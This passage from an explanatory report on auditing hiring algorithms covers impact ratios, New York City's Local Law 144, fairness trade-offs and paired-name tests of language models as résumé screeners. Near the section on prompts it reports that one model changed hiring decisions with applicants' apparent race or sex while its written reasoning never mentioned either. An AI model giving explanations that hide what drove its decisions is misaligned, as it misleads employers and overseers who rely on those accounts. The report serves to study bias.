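| Cut-off | Share of A passing | Share of B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 70.6% | 0.88 |
| Middling | 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
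| Strict | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

The same tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule at a firm with many vacancies and fail it at a firm with few. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) lists this dependence on selectivity among the rule's limitations, along with how the rule treats statistical significance.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to audit automated hiring tools, and its rules avoid the choice of a cut-off. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the example, if A and B are the same size, 56 per cent of A and 44 per cent of B score above the median, so B's impact ratio is 0.79. An employer that interviews only the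 very top scorers would have a far larger disparity than its published audit showed.

### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing selection rates by sex and by race separately can miss a disparity between groups defined by both. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 50 white men, 50 Black women, 30 white women and 30 Black men. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants. But white women and Black men are selected at three-fifths the rate of the other two groups.

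The city therefore requires ratios for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. Its rules include an illustrative audit with 14 such groups, in which white men have the highest selection rate, 52.2 per cent. The only ratio below four-fifths is 0.79, for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and the difference from white men's selection rate has a z of only about 0.9. The tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, a ratio of 0.81. That ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the difference from white men's rate has a z of about 2.5, so chance is a much weaker explanation for it.

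Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor compares 13 groups with white men, testing each gap at the 5 per cent level, an unbiased tool would show at least one statistically significant gap nearly half the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. The auditor can require stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. Combining several years of data helps, provided the tool has stayed the same.

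The city also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's own example, this would remove the 17 women, 24 Native American and Alaska Native men, and 32 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women. The exclusion keeps out unreliable ratios, but it also means nobody reports how the tool treats these applicants.

### When nobody recorded race or sex

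Many employers do not ask applicants about their race or sex, and many applicants who are asked decline to answer. If those who decline are selected at a different rate from those who answer, the ratios of selection rates between groups will be wrong.

Analysts in the United States who lack data on race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The method multiplies each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives an 80 per cent chance that the applicant is Black.

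Such estimates can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Take 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, with true selection rates of 40 and 28 per cent, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose an analyst misclassifies 20 per cent of each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets selected. The applicants labelled A then include 200 people from B, and the measured selection rate for A falls to 37.6 per cent. The measured rate for B rises to 30.4 per cent. The measured ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold.

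The error can also exaggerate the disparity, because an address may be related to both race and selection. Suppose the 200 members of B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods went to better schools, and the employer selects 40 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent of the rest of B. The analyst counts all 200, including the 80 selected, as members of A, and counts members of A who live in mostly B neighbourhoods as members of B. If the employer selects 28 per cent of those members of A and 43 per cent of the rest of A, the true ratio is still 0.70 but the measured ratio is 0.60. Weighting each person by the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group, instead of assigning everyone to the likelier group, does not reliably correct either error.

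New York City bars auditors from using inferred demographic data. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says that an employer without enough data of its own may use records from other employers that use the same tool. It may also use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. An employer can use other firms' records only if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time, but the firms need not be hiring for the same type of job. The ban avoids errors of inference, but combining data can hide disparities or create false ones, as the engineering and marketing example shows.

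### Looking for the cause

A low impact ratio does not show what caused it. An auditor can rerun the model without a suspect feature, such as employment gaps, and see how much the ratio changes. The auditor can also compare the groups' selection rates among applicants with the same qualifications. If the gap disappears, a difference in qualifications may explain it, though the employer must still show that those qualifications matter for the job.

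Comparing selection rates among equally qualified applicants works only if the measure of qualification is unbiased, and managers' ratings may be biased. Equal selection rates also do not prove that applicants' identity has no effect on a tool's decisions. If the women in a pool have better experience than the men, a tool could penalise them for their sex and still select both groups at the same rate. An experiment that changes only the name on an application tests for this directly.

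### Why one tool cannot equalise every error

An employer that knows who was really qualified could compare the tool's mistakes as well as its selection rates. Three measures matter here:

- Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- The miss rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

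Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows that if groups have different base rates, a model generally can't have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for every group. The paper is about risk scores for criminal defendants, but the same arithmetic applies to hiring.

Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, p the precision and m the miss rate. The tool correctly selects b × (1 − m) of the group. Since a share p of everyone it selects is qualified, it must also wrongly select b × (1 − m) × (1 − p) ÷ p. Unqualified people make up 1 − b of the group, and dividing by that number gives

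false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − p) ÷ p × (1 − m)

Once an employer fixes precision and the miss rate, the base rate (the share of a group that is qualified) determines the false positive rate. If precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A is qualified and only 30 per cent of group B, the false positive rate is higher in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
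|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 60 ÷ 700 = 0.086 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

An unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified applicant from B. The employer could lower A's false positive rate to 0.086 and keep its precision at 0.8, but the tool would then have to reject about 66 per cent of A's qualified applicants instead of 20 per cent.

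Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They began with calibration, which means that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent are qualified in each group. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of a group's qualified members and y that of its unqualified members, so that

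b = b × x + (1 − b) × y

Rearranging gives b ÷ (1 − b) = y ÷ (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the right-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. This fails only for a perfect score, where x is 1 and y is 0 and the division is impossible, but employers do not have perfect scores.

These proofs support a limited version of the claim that disparity is unavoidable. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, at least one of these measures will differ between the groups. But an employer can still equalise selection rates, or another measure it considers more important. The proofs also take the base rates as given. If "qualified" only means that a biased manager rated someone highly, the difference between 50 and 30 per cent may come from that bias.

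Selection rates come first in employment law in the United States, Britain and the EU. In the table, B's impact ratio is 0.60, so its members could begin a claim even though the tool is equally precise for both groups. Accuracy matters only later, when the employer has to justify the tool. None of these legal systems requires equal miss rates or equal false positive rates. The Uniform Guidelines come closest, because they treat a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower but does the job at least as well.

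### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether a government can get employers to measure and publish their selection rates. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Audits need only cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they may not reveal disparities by age or disability.

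New York City's Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) tells employers that the law does not require them to take any specific action after a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules limit this to employers that rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. Two firms could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that after the city adopted this definition in April 2023, several clients of one lawyer set their audits aside, saying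 that people were involved enough in their decisions.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examines what employers did in the law's first months. For the study, 155 students looked for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of lower-paid workers.

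These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell why an employer hasn't posted an audit. It may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

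The published audits are poor evidence about the tools that employers use. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had left out 20 per cent of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these omissions concerned indigenous groups. Employers also had a reason to publish only good results. The maximum fine for ignoring the law works out at $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination suit. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results.

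Little had changed a year later, when Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (September 2024) counted about 25 companies with audits and found that the city had brought no enforcement actions. Some employers had avoided the tools altogether. Avoiding them reduces bias from software, but nobody knows whether the human screening that replaces it is fairer, because the law does not require employers to publish selection rates for human decisions.

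In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to its public helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

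The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and the data used. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither review could show how many other companies had failed to publish a required audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and seek technical help in reviewing them. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Without that work, its view that non-compliance is not widespread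 is hard to assess, because applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them.

The city gave the department more money and staff in 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells clients it expects tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner that year. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though it also lists pricing and subscriptions among the department's priorities. A bill before the City Council would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but it does not change what Local Law 144 requires of private employers.

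## Paired tests: changing only the applicant's apparent identity

A paired test submits the same application twice and changes only a cue to identity, such as the name. It can show whether a tool that rejected a woman would have accepted the same application from a man, which an outcome audit can't show because it compares different people. Collier ran a paired test at St George's when he had an administrator change the sex and ethnicity on a single application. Social scientists have sent matched applications to employers since at least 1970, and in the 2020s researchers began trying the method on language models.

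### Field experiments on employers

Some early researchers sent pairs of trained people, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), listed the weaknesses of this approach. Two people always differ in ways an employer may notice, and knowing the purpose of the study may change how testers behave. Written applications avoid both problems.

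Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans but were not recognised as Black by many people.

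Applicants with white names received about one callback for every 10 résumés, and those with Black names one for every 15. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials helped white applicants more, so the racial gap was wider among the stronger résumés. Names can also suggest social class, but the study found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

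Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted at about the same average rate, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

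The applications differed only at random, apart from the names and other cues the researchers controlled, so Kline and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence of disparate treatment, whatever the employer's motive. They are unsure whether the statistics alone would win a lawsuit, but regulators could use them to decide which companies to investigate.

### McNemar's test on a language model

An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so field researchers send résumés that are similar but not identical. A language model handles each request separately, so a tester can give it the same record twice and change only the name.

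Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, based their test on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give the applicant a telephone interview.

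Only pairs with two different answers reveal anything about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same answer to both names in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it passed only the white name, and in 443 it passed only the Black name. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of white names. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin, and about 698 would favour each race. McNemar's test measures how far the real counts depart from an even split. With b for the first count and c for the second, it calculates

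χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

Chance produces a value above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation for 185.6. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, passed only the white name in 1,099 pairs and only the Black name in 1,183. Its value is 83² ÷ 2,282, or 3.0, which is below 3.84.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If an auditor treated GPT-3.5-turbo's white and Black applicants as two unrelated groups, the z-statistic from the previous section would be about 8. The paired equivalent, the square root of 185.6, is 13.6.

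### The reversal in later models

Gao and colleagues ran the test on 14 models from eight developers. They also compared men and women in 48,048 pairs for 13 of the models. In the table, a plus sign means the model favoured white names or men, and "n.s." means the gap is not statistically significant. The pass rates come from the race test.

| Model | Year | Pass rate | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
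|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
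| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The study dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

Only the 2023 model favoured white names or men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, though the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or sex in 2026.

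Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected models' bias and then moved some of them back towards neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they also suspect that post-training is the cause. This explanation fits the evidence that post-trained models often reverse the historical bias when a name makes race obvious. But it remains a hypothesis, because neither team compared versions of a model before and after post-training.

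The reversal also rests on a single older model, GPT-3.5, and other tests of that model got different results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation. The evidence that recent models seldom favour white names in this kind of test is much stronger than the evidence that older models generally did.

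An unexplained difference between the two halves of the study is another reason for some caution. GPT-oss-120b passed 13 per cent of applicants in the test on race and 45 per cent in the test on sex, although the researchers say they used the same prompt throughout. The unknown cause of this difference affected the pass rate far more than any name did.

### A small average gap can hide many changed decisions

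GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, yet it gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 per cent of the total. It passed only the white name in 1,382 of these pairs and only the Black name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out. Since the model passed so few people, nearly half of the applicants it passed would have failed with the other name in their pair.

These changes may have causes other than race. A model may respond differently to two names associated with the same race, and some models give varying answers to an identical request. Pairs with two white names, or with the same name twice, would show how often this happens, but Gao and colleagues did not include any.

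Keita and colleagues tested whether changing the sex on a résumé altered GPT-4o-mini's job recommendations more than repeating the same prompt did. They measured the overlap between two lists of five job titles on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same five titles. Lists for the male and female versions of a résumé scored 0.53, and two lists for an identical prompt scored 0.52, so changing the sex made no more difference than asking again. The test covered only eight résumés.

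A résumé without a name is another useful control, because a test that compares only two names would miss a penalty they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with Black, Hispanic and white names against nameless copies. One Gemini model marked down an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job whenever the résumé had a name associated with any of the three groups. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B likewise gave the original résumé a higher average score than versions with racial cues.

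Averages can also conceal opposite effects within a group. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues varied race and sex together by randomly assigning names to résumés, which several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, then scored. *AI in hiring*, their summary for VoxDev, reports that across about 361,000 résumés the models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Black women did comparatively well, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, so a single comparison of Black and white names would have combined the men's disadvantage with the women's advantage. Gao and colleagues combined men and women when calculating racial gaps, so a gap near zero in their table could hide the same pattern.

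### What a gap of three points means

A gap in pass rates matters more when fewer people pass. If 60 per cent of one group and 57 per cent of the other pass, the impact ratio is 0.95, and the second group loses one pass in 20. If the rates are 10 and 7 per cent, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.70 and the second group loses three passes in 10. The table applies this arithmetic to some real tests. For the language models, it places the two groups' pass rates equally far above and below the overall rate.

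| Test | Favoured group | Other group | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | White names, 9.7% | Black names, 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Employers, Kline and colleagues | White names, 25.1% | Black names, 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White names, 92.1% | Black names, 89.9% | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black names, 43.5% | White names, 40.5% | 3.0 | 0.93 |
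| Claude 3 Haiku | Women, 27.9% | Men, 22.1% | 5.8 | 0.79 |

GPT-3.5-turbo had almost the same gap in percentage points as the employers that Kline and colleagues tested, but it passed so many applicants that the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. Claude 3 Haiku favored women enough to bring the ratio for men just below four-fifths, even though each man's record was identical to a woman's.

Pass rates can mislead when nearly everyone passes. If 97 per cent of one group and 94 per cent of another pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.97, but members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. A tool that passes 91 per cent of applicants also screens out very few, so an employer would probably make it stricter, and these results don't show what the gap would be then.

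### Interviews, salaries and rankings

Researchers have found different biases partly because they asked models for different things. Gerszberg and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024 the same résumés and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay. Across all models, women were about 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. A study of hiring decisions alone would not have shown that every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, but in consulting, Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men when the prompt included a statement about diversity.

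Keita and colleagues studied salaries in more detail. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models each estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

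The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns (such as "Mr." and "he/him") and some descriptive wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate the effect of the names from that of the wording, the researchers also combined male names with the female wording, and female names with the male wording, in 300 of the résumés. The table gives the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions.

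| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The name, title and pronouns accounted for 59 per cent of DeepSeek's gap, 36 per cent of Llama's and 32 per cent of Mistral's. The wording accounted for the rest. In the role of senior expert, only Llama gave significantly higher estimates for the male name, title and pronouns, but male wording raised the estimates of all four models.

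The distinction also matters legally. A higher salary for "Mr." is disparate treatment, whereas a higher salary for a "technical lead" responds to something an applicant might really have done. The latter disadvantages women only if their résumés use such phrases less often, as was true of the verbs that Amazon's tool preferred.

Keeping the wording the same also removes one apparent conflict. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview test by Gao and colleagues but gave the male versions higher salaries here. With identical wording, its salary estimates show no significant advantage for men. The conflict remains for DeepSeek. One of its models favoured women for interviews, while another gave higher salary estimates when only the name was changed to a male one, so either the task or the model version must affect the result.

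In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found another pattern in ranking. They tested models that turn documents into vectors. Such a system can select the résumés whose vectors are closest to a job description's, without ever making a yes-or-no decision. According to the University of Washington, where the two work, the models favoured white names 85 per cent of the time and women's names 11 per cent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

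The 85 per cent is the share of comparisons that favoured white names. It does not mean that a white applicant was 85 per cent more likely to be selected, and the margins in those comparisons could have been small. Wilson and Caliskan also found that the length of a document and how often a name appears in ordinary text affected selection, so part of the effect may come from a name's rarity. They tested ranking models rather than chatbots that answer "yes" or "no", so their results neither contradict the later reversal nor show that it has also occurred in ranking tools.

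### Prompts and job descriptions

The surrounding text can change the result even when the model, task and names stay the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that race and sex made almost no difference when they used a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

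Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt included information about the technology company Meta and asked for only a "yes" or "no", GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first, then came back when the researchers added the 10 per cent limit. For that last test they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers removed Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

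The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that checks for discrimination by reading a model's explanations could therefore miss a bias that a paired test would find.

Context can shift bias in different directions. In *JobFair* (2024), Wang and Wu found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in health care. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote two versions of each of 20 job advertisements, one with phrases about equal opportunity and the other with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version greatly lowered non-white candidates' scores. They tested six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the candidate profiles stated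 race outright, which real résumés rarely do.

These experiments show that relying on someone else's test is risky. A vendor's product consists of a model and a set of instructions, and each employer adds its own job descriptions. Gao and colleagues gave their models a job title, company, place and date, while Karvonen and Marks usually left out detailed job descriptions, so neither prompt closely matches a working product. An employer would learn more from a paired test of its own tool with its own job advertisements, and would need to repeat the test whenever the model or instructions changed.

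### Names are only one cue

Swapping names does not test the effect of other signs of identity in a résumé. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory universities to signal white ones. Models favoured the candidates affiliated with Howard and Morehouse. Hiding names, a common precaution among employers, would therefore not have hidden race from the models.

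Richer cues are more realistic but harder to interpret. A college also suggests prestige, region and subjects studied, so changing the college changes more than the applicant's apparent race. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same cities to limit this problem. They also found that suppressing the model's internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap, which is better evidence that the model was responding to race.

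Models can also fail to recognise the group a tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race or ethnicity in a sample of their résumés. The models were right at least 98 per cent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48 per cent of the time for Native American versions and 8 per cent for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and white versions therefore partly means comparing résumés whose racial identity the models recognise with résumés whose racial identity they usually do not.

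### Unequal records

A paired test holds the applicant's record constant, so it can detect unequal treatment of equal records. For the same reason, its main limit is that it cannot detect a rule that harms a group because its members' records differ.

The made-up résumé screener from the section on the law passed 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women because it marked down gaps in employment. If an auditor resubmitted all 1,000 applications with men's names changed to women's and women's to men's, both versions of every application would get the same decision, because the model ignores names. With no split pairs, the screener would pass the test perfectly, even though its impact ratio is 0.70. The health-cost program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would also have passed, because it did not use race.

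An auditor can learn more by changing the suspected feature instead of the name. Suppose that adding an employment gap to otherwise identical résumés lowers the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, and that 40 per cent of the women in the pool have such a gap, compared with 15 per cent of the men. The penalty then lowers women's pass rate by 40 × (0.40 − 0.15), or 10 points, more than men's, which accounts for 10 of the 12 points of difference between them. This calculation requires data on real applicants, which invented pairs cannot supply.

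A tool can also fail a paired test and still select two groups at equal rates, so passing one kind of test is little evidence that the tool would pass the other. To check for both kinds of discrimination, an employer has to run a paired test, which mainly detects disparate treatment, and an outcome audit, which mainly detects disparate impact.

### Separating the routes from identity to score

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure both kinds of effect with one set of résumés. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population surveys, so that education, experience, names and home states differed between groups roughly as they do in the workforce. They then divided the effect of sex or race on a model's score into three parts:

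total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and the proxies are the applicant's name and state. To find the direct effect of sex, for example, the researchers estimate how the average score would change if women became men but kept their qualifications, names and states. The rest of the total effect is indirect, and the researchers split it between qualifications and proxies by changing first one and then the other. The order can change the result, so they average the results from both orders.

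A paired test can reveal disparities that cancel out in average scores. Suppose the direct effect of gender favours women by 4 points, while men gain 3 points through qualifications and 1 through proxies. Men and women would then have the same average score, and an outcome audit would find no disparity.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. Some models read text and others read images of résumés, with or without a photograph.

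| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé had no photograph and did not state race or sex | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A single combination can show more than one pattern. Cancellation was uncommon, and so were disparities that came from qualifications alone. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

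The direct effects without photographs are puzzling, because a model can learn an applicant's sex only from what is on the résumé. Yu and colleagues suggest that models infer it from details such as names, but the effect of names should count under the proxy route. Their method sorts features with many possible values into broader groups, so the "direct" effect may include information in individual names that the grouping discards. If so, the direct and proxy routes are less distinct than the totals suggest.

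Yu and colleagues describe disparities that arise through qualifications as potentially justifiable and those that arise through names and addresses as impermissible, though they acknowledge that other divisions are possible. Duke Power's diploma requirement would count as a qualification under this scheme, yet the company lost its case because it could not show that a diploma had anything to do with the work. Years of experience similarly reflect time spent caring for children. The method cannot justify the weight a model gives to each qualification, so an employer would still have to do that.

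No one has confirmed that the method measures each route correctly. Yu and colleagues propose building models with a known bias that acts through names or through experience, then checking whether the method's estimates match it, but they leave that to future work.

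## Whether algorithms are more unequal than the people they replace

Outcome audits and paired tests measure a tool on its own. An employer deciding how to screen applicants also needs to know how its recruiters would treat the same people, and field experiments on callbacks show that recruiters discriminate too. Switching to a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 would reduce the disparity if the recruiters' ratio is 0.60, but increase it if their ratio is 0.90.

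### What an investigator can inspect

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. An investigator can't rerun the manager's decision with one fact about the applicant changed, but can do this with a model and see whether the score changes.

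"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes between two programs. The screener gives each applicant a score, and the trainer uses past data to produce the screener. Reading the screener's code may reveal little about why one group scores lower than another. But the people who set up the trainer had to choose an outcome to predict, a set of past cases and a list of features. If they kept records, an investigator can retrain the model with a different choice and see how much of the gap disappears, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical costs with chronic conditions as the outcome to predict. Any gap that remains may reflect disadvantages from before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

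St George's fits this argument. Its selection panel graded applicants much as Franglen's program did, but only the program set penalties in points that an outsider could read.

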